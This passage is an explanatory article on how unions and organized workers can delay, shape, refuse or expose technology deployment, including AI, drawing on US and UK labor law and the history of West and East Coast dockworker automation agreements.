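# Organized workers as a check on how AI systems are deployed

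## What workers can bargain over and what gives them leverage

Workers who act together can influence how their employer uses new technology. Most do it through a trade union, an organization that negotiates pay and conditions for its members. Others use elected staff bodies or open letters, or decline to do particular work. Unions have bargained over machines for well over a century, and they now bargain over artificial intelligence too. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), lists limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement among the safeguards unions have already won.

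Those safeguards mostly protect the workers themselves, but some workers also organize to protect the public. A dockworker who bargains over an automated crane usually wants to keep a job or get a share of the savings, while an engineer who objects to a weapons contract is thinking of people outside the company. The two aims can overlap, as when a nurse who wants the power to overrule software has both a job and patients in mind. But legislators built labor law around workers' own conditions, so it gives much less help to people who organize to protect the public.

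Workers can check a technology in four ways. They can delay a deployment (the moment when an employer puts a system to real use) by making managers negotiate first or sit out a strike. They can set its terms, such as who operates the system and what happens to the people it displaces. They can refuse it, through a contract clause that bans the system or by declining to build or run it. They can also expose it by telling the public what managers would have kept internal. Workers can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a union that wins only severance pay has set terms without delaying the system, and an open letter may expose a project that still goes ahead on schedule.

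### From a vote to a contract

A union gets its legal standing from recognition, which means the employer accepts that the union bargains for its staff. An employer can recognize a union voluntarily, or a public body can order it to. In the United States, that body is the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency that runs workplace elections and hears charges against employers and unions. The employees the union represents in negotiations make up the bargaining unit.

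Union recognition can gain workers very little. In 1977, First National Maintenance had about 35 workers cleaning a Brooklyn nursing home. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), a majority of them chose a hospital workers' union in an election the Board ran on March 31. The Board certified the result in May, and in July the union wrote to ask for a meeting. The company, which was losing money on the cleaning contract, did not answer. On July 28 it gave the cleaners three days' notice that their jobs were ending and refused the union's request for a delay.

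Britain has a more elaborate procedure, run by a tribunal called the Central Arbitration Committee. Under the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, the union first writes to the employer, who has ten working days to reply. If the employer is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another twenty working days to do so. If that fails, the union applies to the Committee, which can accept the application only if the employer has at least 21 workers and at least 10 percent of the proposed bargaining unit already belong to the union. If more than half are members, the Committee may order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that since April 6, 2026, a simple majority of votes cast has been enough, whereas the old rule also required 40 percent support. According to *Trade Union Recognition*, by the law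 firm Thompsons, ministers now have the power to cut the 10 percent membership threshold to as little as 2 percent.

Even a successful application for union recognition can take months, and the employer can deploy a lot of software in that time. The rail union RMT applied for recognition at Premier Rail Services on April 22, 2026, and the Central Arbitration Committee issued its *Recognition Decision* (2026) on September 3.

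Once a union has recognition, American law obliges the employer to meet it and bargain in good faith. It does not oblige anyone to agree. On the subjects that the duty covers, the employer may not impose a change without bargaining first, and if talks reach a dead end each side can use its economic weapons, the strike above all. If they succeed, the result is a collective agreement, a binding contract on the terms of work that usually runs for a fixed number of years. (In Britain the law presumes that the two sides did not mean the agreement itself to be enforceable in court, so its terms mostly take effect through each worker's own employment contract.)

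When a contract doesn't mention a new technology, how freely a US employer can introduce it without bargaining depends on who sits on the National Labor Relations Board. In December 2024, the Board limited employers' freedom to change working conditions without notice and bargaining, and dropped a standard from the first Trump administration that had given managers much more room (Placeres, 2024). That ruling may not last. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026, and Law360, in *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, expected the new majority to start reconsidering union-friendly precedents. Some organizers now keep their cases away from the Board. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026) describes student workers who withdrew their own union petition because the precedent behind it was under threat.

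In unionized American workplaces, an arbitrator usually enforces the contract. The union files a complaint, called a grievance, and takes it up through the levels of management. If it isn't settled, it goes to grievance arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether the employer broke the agreement and what the remedy is. Courts seldom overturn the result. But the arbitrator can apply only what the two sides wrote down, so a vague promise to "consult on AI" gives the union a weak case.

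The National Labor Relations Board handles cases in which an employer refuses to bargain at all, and employers risk little there by stalling. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports a February decision in which the Board's two Republican members declined to make employers compensate workers for unlawfully refusing to bargain while contesting a union's election win.

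Strikes also carry risks for workers. According to *The Right to Strike*, a guide from the NLRB's General Counsel, an employer may not fire people who strike for better pay or conditions but may, under certain circumstances, replace them. If the replacements are permanent, the NLRB explains elsewhere, the strikers have to wait for a suitable opening. Workers who strike against an employer's breach of labor law are safer, because the employer must take them back even if that means dismissing their replacements. Most American union contracts contain a no-strike clause, and anyone who breaks it can lose their job. There is an exception for conditions abnormally dangerous to health, such as the NLRB's example of a spray-painting shop with a defective ventilation system.

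### Two Supreme Court cases and a short British list

Congress limited the American duty to bargain to "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." These are mandatory subjects. Most other lawful matters are permissive subjects. The two sides may discuss them and include them in a contract, but neither may press them to the point of deadlock. The boundary can be surprising, as in spring 2026, when the NLRB decided that the rules for electing an orchestra's players committee, the union's on-site representatives, were not a mandatory subject.

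Automation falls close to that boundary, which two cases help define. The earlier case began in 1959 at a factory in Emeryville, California. Four days before the maintenance workers' contract expired, the company told their union that a new one would be "pointless" because it had decided to give the work to an outside contractor. It expected to save about $225,000 a year. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. The same work would continue in the same plant under similar conditions, with no new capital investment. The savings were to come from a smaller workforce, reduced benefits and less overtime, all of which unions and employers regularly negotiate. The union was entitled to bargain even though it might have had nothing useful to offer.

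The Court also upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay, though only from the date of the Board's decision in their favor. The Court ruled more than five years after they lost their jobs.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but worried about where it might lead. In a separate opinion that two colleagues joined, he gave investment in "labor-saving machinery" as an example of a decision that lies "at the core of entrepreneurial control," and so outside the duty to bargain. His opinion was not binding, but the majority relied on its reasoning seventeen years later in the Brooklyn cleaners' case.

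The U.S. Supreme Court majority distinguished choices about advertising, financing and "product type and design," which affect employment only indirectly, from work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs, which are almost entirely about employment. First National Maintenance's decision to drop the nursing home fell somewhere between, because it eliminated jobs for reasons unrelated to how the company treated its staff. The Court held that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. First National Maintenance did not have to bargain over the decision itself, but it did have to bargain over the effects, and it eventually agreed on severance pay with the union.

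The judges disagreed about what bargaining would have achieved. The administrative judge who first heard the case thought that talks with the union might have produced a way to move the cleaners elsewhere in the business, or that the company might have persuaded the nursing home to keep them on. The justices in the majority thought that a union in that position would mostly try to delay or halt the closing, and that any ideas it had would come up anyway in bargaining over the closing's effects. They warned that a duty to bargain over the decision could hand unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay," and that publicity might hurt the business. Someone who wants workers to act as a check on AI deployment could see both effects as reasons to support such a duty.

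In a footnote, the majority took no position on automation, plant relocations or sales, leaving them to be judged "on their particular facts." The Board later distinguished decisions based on labor costs from decisions that change the nature or direction of the business. If an insurer replaces claims handlers with an AI system that does the same job for less money, the case looks much like *Fibreboard*. If the insurer uses AI to launch a product it could not offer before, the case is closer to the cleaners' case. Many real projects will do some of both, and as of early 2026 the Board had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI.

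A union has a stronger legal claim to bargain over the effects of a decision than over the decision itself. Labor law has always covered severance, retraining and the order in which people leave, and an employer must bargain over these even when it has no duty to bargain over the decision. In a case that Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026, the Board found that Forepeak Steel was free to shut down its whole business but had broken the law by not bargaining over the effects on its staff. However, bargaining over effects begins only after the employer has made the important choice.

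It is even harder for unions to force bargaining over a company's choice of products and customers. The cleaners' case was about whether a company could drop a customer without bargaining, and a demand that an AI developer drop a military customer would probably fare no better. The Court also lists product design among the remote subjects. An American union can therefore insist on bargaining over a chatbot's effects on its members' jobs, but the chatbot's safety for the public will usually be a permissive subject at best.

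British law has a similar effect with a shorter list. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure may bargain over "pay, hours and holidays," and over more only if the employer agrees. These terms can be read somewhat broadly. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the airline had accepted a duty to negotiate over pilots' rosters only in a few limited respects. The High Court sided with the airline, but the pilots' union won on appeal. The employer must also consult a recognized union about training. Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions notes that the union may also receive information for bargaining and be consulted over redundancies. None of these rights covers what the company sells or to whom, and staff organizing at Google DeepMind have had to argue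 around that limit. Works councils in Germany and France have broader rights to be consulted.

### When the aim is ethical or political

American law protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld that protection for employees who walked out because their workplace was too cold. Those employees were protesting their own working conditions. Employees who stop work because of what a product may do to strangers have a much weaker claim, and they can be fired if the law doesn't protect them.

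A union may ask one company to stop doing business with another, but the NLRB warns that it may not strike to force the company to do so. This ban applies even when the motive is political. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Supreme Court applied it to dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. A strike to make an AI company cancel a contract with a weapons maker would conflict with that precedent.

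In Britain, a union that calls a strike can be sued unless it has statutory immunity, because calling a strike normally means inducing people to break their contracts. The barrister Ludlow explains in *Industrial Action* that the immunity applies only when the union acts "in contemplation or furtherance" of a trade dispute. The statute's definition, under the heading *Meaning of "trade dispute" in Part V*, requires a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed matters such as terms of employment, physical working conditions or dismissals. The law firm Stone King concludes that a "political" strike may often be unlawful. Action against a company other than the workers' own employer may also be unlawful, and the Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes* lists it among the ways a union can lose its immunity.

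The word "mainly" allows a dispute that is chiefly about workload or job duties to have an ethical motive as well. A union with public-spirited aims therefore has good reason to attach them to an employment demand, such as a right for individual employees to refuse assignments on grounds of conscience. A British union must still hold a ballot before taking action. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, it must also give ten days' notice, and a successful ballot stays valid for twelve months, according to the government's *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016 factsheet*. Industrial action includes refusing to work overtime as well as striking, according to *The law on industrial action* by the conciliation service Acas.

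### Why some strikes hurt more than others

A legal right to strike is of little use if employers can easily do without the strikers. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the classic account of when workers have leverage, using plasterers on a building site. Plasterers can push up their pay if builders have no good substitute for them and if people who want houses will pay more rather than go without. It also helps that plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so even a large raise barely changes the price. Marshall's last condition is that other people in the trade can be pressed into concessions. When the plasterers stop work, bricklayers and landowners lose income too, and may give something up to get work restarted. In a modern strike, this last condition depends on how much everyone else loses from the stoppage.

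In 1932, John Hicks pointed out an exception to the small-share condition. In the textbook version, with other input prices fixed, a 1 percent raise cuts a group's employment by *sη* + (1 − *s*)*σ* percent, where *s* is the group's share of costs, *η* measures how readily customers leave when the price goes up, and *σ* measures how readily the employer can substitute machines or other people. A small share helps only if *η* is bigger than *σ*, so being a minor expense doesn't protect workers whom the employer can easily replace.

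Two invented examples show how much leverage can differ between groups of workers. A container terminal has 50 crane operators, each earning $600 a day. When they walk out, all the containers stop. The terminal does $1 million of business a day, and it recovers half of that later in the week and permanently loses the other half to another port. A call center has 500 agents, each earning $160 a day. Together they take 20,000 calls a day, and each missed call costs the company $10 on average. In a second version of the call center example, the company has software that can answer four out of five calls for 50 cents each.

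| One-day strike | Crane operators | Call center, no software | Call center, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business lost | $500,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of running the software | none | none | $8,000 |
| Wages saved | $30,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Employer's net loss | $470,000 | $120,000 | a gain of $32,000 |
| Net loss per striker | $9,400 | $240 | a gain of $64 |

Each striking crane operator gives up $600 a day in pay and costs the terminal more than fifteen times as much. A 10 percent raise for all 50 operators would cost $3,000 a day, so a one-day strike costs the terminal as much as about 157 days of the raise. The call center agents have some leverage before the software arrives but none afterward, because their employer then makes money from a walkout. With these numbers, a strike stops costing the company anything once the software can handle about 63 percent of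 calls.

A single day is a short test of leverage, which can change over months. Shippers can reroute permanently and a terminal can order automated cranes, while a call center that relies on bad software may lose customers without recording the loss. A contract that covers a whole industry can help with rerouting, because it leaves customers fewer places to go. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026) supports this approach and urges Congress to lift the federal preemption that impedes state-level multi-employer bargaining over AI.

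The agents can best bargain over the software before it works, while a walkout still costs the company $120,000 a day. Specialist engineers at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, may have leverage closer to that of the crane operators, at least while those models cannot do their jobs. But if the engineers want to bargain over a customer or a product, they have far less legal support than a call center agent asking for severance pay.

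## West Coast docks: the 1960 mechanization agreement and what followed

In October 1960, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States agreed to let their employers bring in machines with few restrictions, in exchange for a $29 million fund. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, represented the workers, and shipping lines and cargo-handling companies bargained together as the Pacific Maritime Association. The two organizations still work under a contract that contains much of the 1960 wording, so there are more than sixty years of evidence on how the bargain turned out.

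### Work rules before 1960

In the 1950s longshoremen, who load and unload ships, still moved a lot of cargo by hand. They piled sacks and crates into a sling, and a winch lifted it between ship and dock. Under a 1937 agreement, a sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight men, although most jobs needed only two or four at a time. The men worked "four-on, four-off," half handling cargo while the other half drank coffee and played cards. Other rules created extra work. Cargo that arrived stacked on a pallet had to touch the dock, and longshoremen might unstack and restack it on its way to the ship.

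These rules protected jobs, but they also gave the West Coast the highest dock costs in the country, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971). Keesling (1979) explains in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* that trucks and railroads were already taking coastal cargo, and that union leaders feared the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change. Bridges and his colleagues also doubted that they could hold off machines forever, so in 1957 they informally decided to treat the work rules as property that the members owned and the employers could buy. The employers made a first payment of $1.5 million in 1959, while the two sides negotiated the rest.

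The West Coast union sold its old work rules early, while they still cost employers money every day. Container shipping had begun only in 1956. The East Coast dockworkers' union chose to resist the new technology instead.

### What the two sides signed

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change methods of work, use labor-saving devices and direct the work through their own representatives. They had to follow the existing safety provisions and avoid "speed up," which the two sides defined narrowly as an onerous workload on an individual worker. Higher output from machines or from dropping old rules did not count as "speed up."

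The agreement freed employers from having to hire "unnecessary men" and explicitly forbade four-on, four-off. The old sling limit still applied, but only where longshoremen built the load under the same conditions as before. Elsewhere the employer chose the size of the load, within safe and practical limits. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from the customary eight to four, though the employer had to add two men to unload cargo by hand and four to load it. An employer with a new method had to discuss staffing with the union, but if they disagreed, the employer could use its own number while the dispute continued.

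The union did keep a claim on the work. An employer could decide that cargo didn't need to be sorted or stacked on the dock, but if anyone did that work, it had to be a longshoreman. In later decades the union fought hardest over this kind of claim.

During any dispute, the men had to keep working as the employer directed and take their complaint through the grievance procedure. The one exception was for "bona fide health and safety issues," which could justify a standby, meaning that the men stopped and waited. The union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick." It had given up nearly all its power to delay a new machine but kept the power to stop dangerous work. That exception protected people on the job, but it gave longshoremen no right to stop a machine on the grounds that it might harm the public.

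The employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million already in the fund, that made $29 million. By Keesling's figures for 1960, the annual payment was about 5 percent of longshore labor costs on the whole coast. Some of the money went to retirement, disability and death benefits. A longshoreman who retired could collect up to $7,920 on top of his pension. The rest backed a guarantee that longshoremen would be paid for 35 hours a week if the new methods left them with less work than that.

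The employers limited their risk in several ways:

- If the fund ran short, benefits shrank in proportion. With $5 million available and $6.25 million in claims, for example, each man would get 80 cents on the dollar.
- If the union or a local branch stopped work in breach of the agreement, or defied an arbitrator's ruling on it, the employers could deduct up to $13,650 a day. This was about one day's share of the annual payment. A ten-day stoppage along the whole coast could cost the fund $136,500, which the employers never had to make up.
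- The guarantee did not cover falls in trade. A man who lost hours because of a recession got nothing from it.
- Only "fully registered" men qualified. Longshoremen with limited registration, and the casual workers who took whatever jobs were left, had no share in the fund even though the new rules applied to them too.

The agreement ran until July 1966, so an employer could buy equipment without worrying that the union would demand more money a year later. Economists call this risk hold-up.

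### Who gained from the first contracts

More than a third of the members voted against the deal, Carlsson writes. Younger men were especially critical, and some called it an "old man's contract" because so much of the money went to people about to retire. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions that earlier workers had handed down. Men who found the sling loads getting heavier wrote complaints about "Bridges Loads" on the pier walls.

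The economist Paul Hartman published the main study of the agreement in 1969. According to Keesling, Hartman estimated that productivity was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent above it by 1964, and thought the end of the restrictive rules was the most important cause. These estimates are rough because the mix of cargo kept changing. The employers built an elaborate system for measuring productivity but abandoned it after 1963 as statistically unacceptable.

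Estimates of what the employers saved under the first contract also vary. Keesling cites a net gain of $120 million, while Carlsson gives savings of about $200 million. Even the lower figure is more than four times the size of the fund. The union seems to have sold its rules for much less than they were worth to the employers, although it might have lost them without any payment if it had waited.

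The table below uses data from the employers' association, as Keesling reproduces them. Bulk cargo such as grain counts at a fifth of its weight, and the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longshore hours (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labor cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
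| Labor cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

During the first contract, labor costs per hour rose about as fast as output per hour, so the labor cost of a ton of cargo was about the same in 1966 as in 1960. Employers saved money because keeping the old rules at the new wages would have cost more, and because ships got back to sea sooner.

Hours of work rose until 1966 because of a boom in trade, which Carlsson attributes largely to the Vietnam War. Average hours never fell below 35 a week, so the guarantee was never needed and about $13 million went unspent. When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, they paid this money out to eligible men at $1,223 each and, at the union's request, dropped the guarantee. The employers promised another $34.5 million over five years, much of it meant to persuade older men to leave. Men who retired at 62 or later after 25 years of service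 would get $13,000, with a deduction for those who delayed.

The union gave up its guarantee the year before hours began falling. By 1977 the coast handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 with half the hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of registered longshoremen fell 15.3 percent between January 1960 and January 1971, from 14,490 to 12,277.

### Containers and the 134-day strike

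Union leaders later admitted that they had underestimated containers. A crane could move a whole container in one lift, and other workers could pack and empty it away from the docks. The 1966 contract made no provision for packing stations just outside the port, where members of another union took over the work. In 1969 the employers agreed to return that work to ILWU members. That promise is still in the contract, through the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Container Freight Station Supplement* (2022).

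The contract expired in the summer of 1971, and on July 1 the union began its first major strike since 1948. It wanted more of the container work and a new pay guarantee with no cap on employer contributions. The two sides also disagreed over wages and "steady men," skilled workers whom an employer kept permanently. Steady men bypassed the union hall, which assigned jobs in rotation. Employers wanted them to run their expensive new cranes.

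President Richard Nixon obtained a court order that halted the strike in October, after 100 days. The strike resumed in January 1972 and lasted another 34 days. The union won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, plus a levy of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed within 50 miles of a port. It also negotiated a 34.3 percent rise in wages and benefits over seventeen months, but a federal board then reduced the first year's portion.

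By the employers' count, these gains cost the strikers $45 million in wages and benefits in the first 100 days alone, well over the whole value of the 1960 fund. Carlsson argues that the final terms differed little from what the employers had offered at the outset, and the union failed to get rid of steady men. The next contract, in 1973, set the employers' contribution to the guarantee at $6 million a year, the ceiling they had asked for in 1971. It also kept the 1960 penalty in a new form, deducting $115,385 for each week in which the union broke the contract.

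Arguments about which jobs count as longshore work have continued ever since. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) traces them to jobs that the 1960 negotiators could not have expected to move, such as tracking cargo and repairing equipment. In late 2012 a few hundred clerks struck at Los Angeles and Long Beach. They had leverage because thousands of other dockworkers, including the crane operators, honored their picket lines. The dispute affected about $1 billion in trade a day.

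### The right to automate terminals

In 2002, after a dispute that shut the ports for 11 days, the union accepted scanners, satellite positioning and software that reads container numbers. In 2008 it accepted "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals." In return, its members got the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment.

In 2010 a jointly appointed arbitrator called the repair work "a huge gain for the Union," and confirmed that the union had in turn agreed to reinforce the employers' right to automate. The employers also paid for some jobs they expected to eliminate. In the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Letter of Understanding* (2008), they added a fourth dockworker, called a swingman, to each container crane's crew in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though both sides recognized that robots might displace the swingmen.

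In one of the 2008 letters, the union and the employers agreed to ask the federal government and three state governors to support cleaner-burning ship fuel, to protect people living near the ports as well as dockworkers. The letter committed them only to lobbying, on an issue where they already agreed.

The contract allowed automation, so dockworkers who wanted to stop a particular project had to find a way outside the contract. In 2019 the union's Los Angeles branch appealed against a coastal development permit for automation at a terminal. In its *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), the Pacific Maritime Association called the appeal "an end-run" around the labor contract and quoted the clause in which the union had accepted that robots would replace some equipment operators.

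The Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2022), which runs to July 2028, still contains that clause, the 1960 promise not to interfere with labor-saving devices, and the narrow definition of speedup. If the two sides disagree about how the clause applies, a joint committee must meet within 72 hours. If that fails, the arbitrator holds a hearing within another 72 hours and decides within 72 more. The union can therefore use this process to delay an employer for about nine days at most, and only if the employer waits for the ruling.

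The last contract had expired in July 2022, and it took the two sides almost a year to agree on this one. The union did win some new limits on automation:

- Employers may not run cargo equipment remotely from anywhere outside the terminal. A crane operator's job can move to an office with a joystick, but not to a cheaper city.
- Until the contract ends, employers may not use machines to replace the longshoremen who fit and remove the locking cones that hold stacked containers together.
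- Any terminal that introduces automated equipment must hire a minimum crew, including two remote crane operators for each console and clerks who deal with problems the software cannot resolve.
- The minimum number of mechanics depends on the equipment. The employer needs one for each ship-to-shore crane, one for every two automated stacking cranes and one for every four driverless vehicles. A terminal with 12, 60 and 80 of these would need 62 mechanics.

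The minimum crews do not apply to the four terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach that had already automated or planned to, even if they add more machines. An employer may also lay off mechanics when cargo volumes fall. The contract requires only that the parties discuss and address the introduction of artificial intelligence. However, the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024) describes a stronger remedy for breaking the rules on who does the work. If an arbitrator finds that a new automated operation violates longshoremen's rights, the employer must stop automating until it fixes the violation.

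As in 1960, much of what the union won was money. The Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) raises basic pay from $46.23 an hour to $60.85 by July 2027, or about 32 percent. It also lets longshoremen with enough service retire at 59½ on an unreduced pension if they apply before the end of June 2027.

### Rival studies of the Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals

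Most of the evidence on what the 2008 bargain did to jobs comes from two terminals, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal, which use driverless vehicles and automated stacking cranes. Each side published a study of the terminals in 2022, around the time contract talks began.

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, commissioned Nacht and Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, according to gCaptain's *West Coast Port Employers Laud Automation Ahead of Labor Talks*. The union paid for Flaming and Burns's *Someone Else's Ocean* (2022). The UCLA report came out in January 2024, after the California legislature had ordered an inquiry.

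| | Employers' study | Union's study | State-commissioned report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Pacific Maritime Association | ILWU | State of California |
| Method | Compared paid hours in 2015 and 2021 | Estimated work lost to automation in 2020 and 2021 | Reviewed research and interviewed ten people from the union, employers, ports and legislature's appointees |
| Main finding | Hours rose 31.5% at the two terminals and 13.9% at the others | Automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year | Benefits uncertain, with risks to jobs and safety |

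The first two findings could both be correct, although they appear to conflict. Nacht and Henry counted total hours worked, while Flaming and Burns looked at the work each container required and estimated how many jobs there would have been without the machines. The employers' own study also found that the two terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled. If hours rose by less than a third while containers doubled, each container took at least 34 percent less work.

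Suppose a terminal used 1,000 hours of labor to move 1,000 containers in 2015, and 1,315 hours to move 2,000 containers in 2021. The employers can say that work increased by 315 hours, while the union can say that automation eliminated 685 hours, because 2,000 containers would have taken 2,000 hours at the old rate.

Whether the port gained or lost work depends on where the extra 1,000 containers would otherwise have gone. If they would have gone to a conventional terminal across the harbor, longshoremen there would have had 1,000 hours of work, so the port has lost 685 hours. If they would have gone to Canada or the East Coast, the port has gained 315.

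Flaming and Burns think most of the extra cargo came from neighboring terminals, as the UCLA Labor Center notes. The two automated terminals' share of the harbor's containers rose from 9 percent in 2013 to about 18 percent. Nacht and Henry emphasize competition from other ports. They expected Los Angeles and Long Beach to run out of room by 2028 unless the two ports packed containers more densely. In 2021, when as many as 100 ships were waiting offshore, the extra capacity probably brought in some cargo that would otherwise have waited or gone elsewhere. In a normal year, the union's explanation seems more likely to account for most of the extra cargo.

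The employers' figures have other problems. They leave out mechanics, whose work automation probably increased, so they probably understate the growth in work. They also treat 2015 as the last year before automation, although TraPac began using automated equipment in 2014. If machines had already reduced hours there by 2015, the figures overstate the later growth.

The two sides also disagree about whether automated terminals are more productive. Nacht and Henry report that the two terminals moved up to twice as many containers per hour of labor as conventional ones, while Flaming and Burns cite research that found automated ports 7 to 15 percent less productive. Part of the disagreement is again about what to measure, because a terminal can have slower cranes and still need fewer people for each container. The UCLA report cites an estimate that automated cranes make 25 to 30 moves an hour,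 compared with 30 to 40 for conventional ones.

The UCLA researchers did not produce their own count of jobs. They had planned to survey dockworkers but dropped the survey because contract talks were under way. Their interviews showed that people outside the union also had doubts about automation. One terminal operator, after watching a competitor struggle with new equipment, did not want to be "the guinea pig." The researchers also describe a separate simulation by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, which assumed that automation would make the ports 10 percent more productive. Even so, it projected between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years than without automation.

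Registered dockworkers have mostly been safe from these losses. The pay guarantee that the union won in 1972 now covers up to 40 hours a week, and GBH's *Before the holiday season, workers at America's busiest ports are fighting the robots* (2022) reports that no union dockworker lost a job to automation in 2020 or 2021. Casual workers, who number more than 10,000 at Los Angeles and Long Beach, have less protection. They have no vote in the union and no medical benefits, and they get the shifts that registered workers leave. They must work enough hours to become registered, which already takes years and takes longer when there is less work.

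## East Coast docks: from container rules to the 2025 contract

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Unlike the West Coast union, which gave up its work rules in exchange for money in 1960, the ILA charged employers for containers that bypassed its members, and then tried to bring some of the lost work back to the pier.

### A charge on every ton

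The ILA accepted containers at first. Its 1959 contract with the New York Shipping Association, which bargained for the port's employers, let employers use any type of container without restriction. In return, the employers promised a royalty on containers that non-ILA workers packed or emptied away from the pier, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted.

The two sides left the rate to arbitrators, who in November 1960 set it at between 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and $1 a ton on ships with a lot of container space. From October 1961, either side could seek a new rate if containers affected jobs much more or much less than before. The award is still an appendix to the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations.

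Employers added a second royalty of $1 a ton in 1971 and a third in 1977, and they still pay all three. The 1960 and 1977 royalties go to dockworkers as extra wages, and the 1971 royalty pays for health care. With later charges for benefits and training, the total is now $5.60 a ton on most containerized cargo, or $56 for a container holding ten tons.

Longshoremen in New York also had a Guaranteed Annual Income plan, which topped up their wages and government benefits to a set minimum. Circuit Judge Mahoney explained in a 1986 ruling that the plan was meant to soften the widespread unemployment that came with containers. For example, if the minimum were $30,000 a year, the plan would pay $8,000 to a longshoreman who earned $18,000 and drew $4,000 in unemployment benefits.

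The guarantee lasted for decades. *North Atlantic Longshoremen, 1934-71*, a chronology of wages and benefits, already lists it. The New York Shipping Association's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* for October 2004 to September 2010 still provided for guarantee payments and for measures to control their cost. By then the guarantee and the container royalty had separate funds. According to Siviq's *Nysa-Ila Gai Fund*, the guarantee fund also paid emergency benefits to dockworkers who lost work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The West Coast union's first guarantee had lasted only until 1966.

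These payments compensated dockworkers but did not save their jobs. Longshoremen in the port of New York worked 43 million hours in 1958 and fewer than 20 million in 1977, although cargo doubled, according to figures quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *New York Shipping Association, Inc. v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1988). The West Coast lost about half its hours over nearly the same period. Capital & Main puts the number of longshoremen in New York and New Jersey at 35,000 in the 1950s and 3,500 several decades later.

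### The 50-mile rule

In 1967 the ILA demanded that its members pack and empty every container that crossed the piers. The strike that followed in 1968 lasted 57 days in New York and more than 100 in the Gulf ports. The two sides then compromised on the Rules on Containers, adopted in 1969.

The rules reserved for ILA members any packing or emptying of containers that would otherwise take place within 50 miles of the port. They did not apply if the cargo's owner used its own employees. Containers from farther away could also go straight onto the ship, and later versions exempted imports that spent at least 30 days in a local warehouse. About 80 percent of containers still crossed the pier unopened, leaving the rest for the dockworkers.

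The rules were hardest on consolidators, companies that combine several small customers' goods in one container. When a consolidator near the port delivered a full container, dockworkers emptied and repacked it. This cost $200 to $325, which the customer usually paid. A shipping line that let the container through without repacking owed $1,000. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* (1980) describes this payment as an alternative to repacking and says the money went to a union welfare fund for surplus longshoremen. Few shipping lines would have chosen the payment, since it was at least three times the cost of repacking.

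From 1973 the rules also stopped shipping lines from supplying containers to consolidators near the port. Two consolidators, Dolphin Forwarding and San Juan Freight Forwarding, lost their supply after the lines serving them incurred about $47,000 in penalties. The D.C. Circuit (1982) noted that the rules had prevented further job losses on the docks but had allegedly exposed small shippers to delays, higher costs, theft and damage.

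### Lawful under labor law, unlawful under shipping law

Consolidators and truckers complained to the National Labor Relations Board. American law generally forbids a union and an employer to agree to boycott another business, but it lets them agree to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done. In several cases in the 1970s, the Board decided that packing containers away from the pier had never been longshoremen's work and that the ILA was trying to take it from other people.

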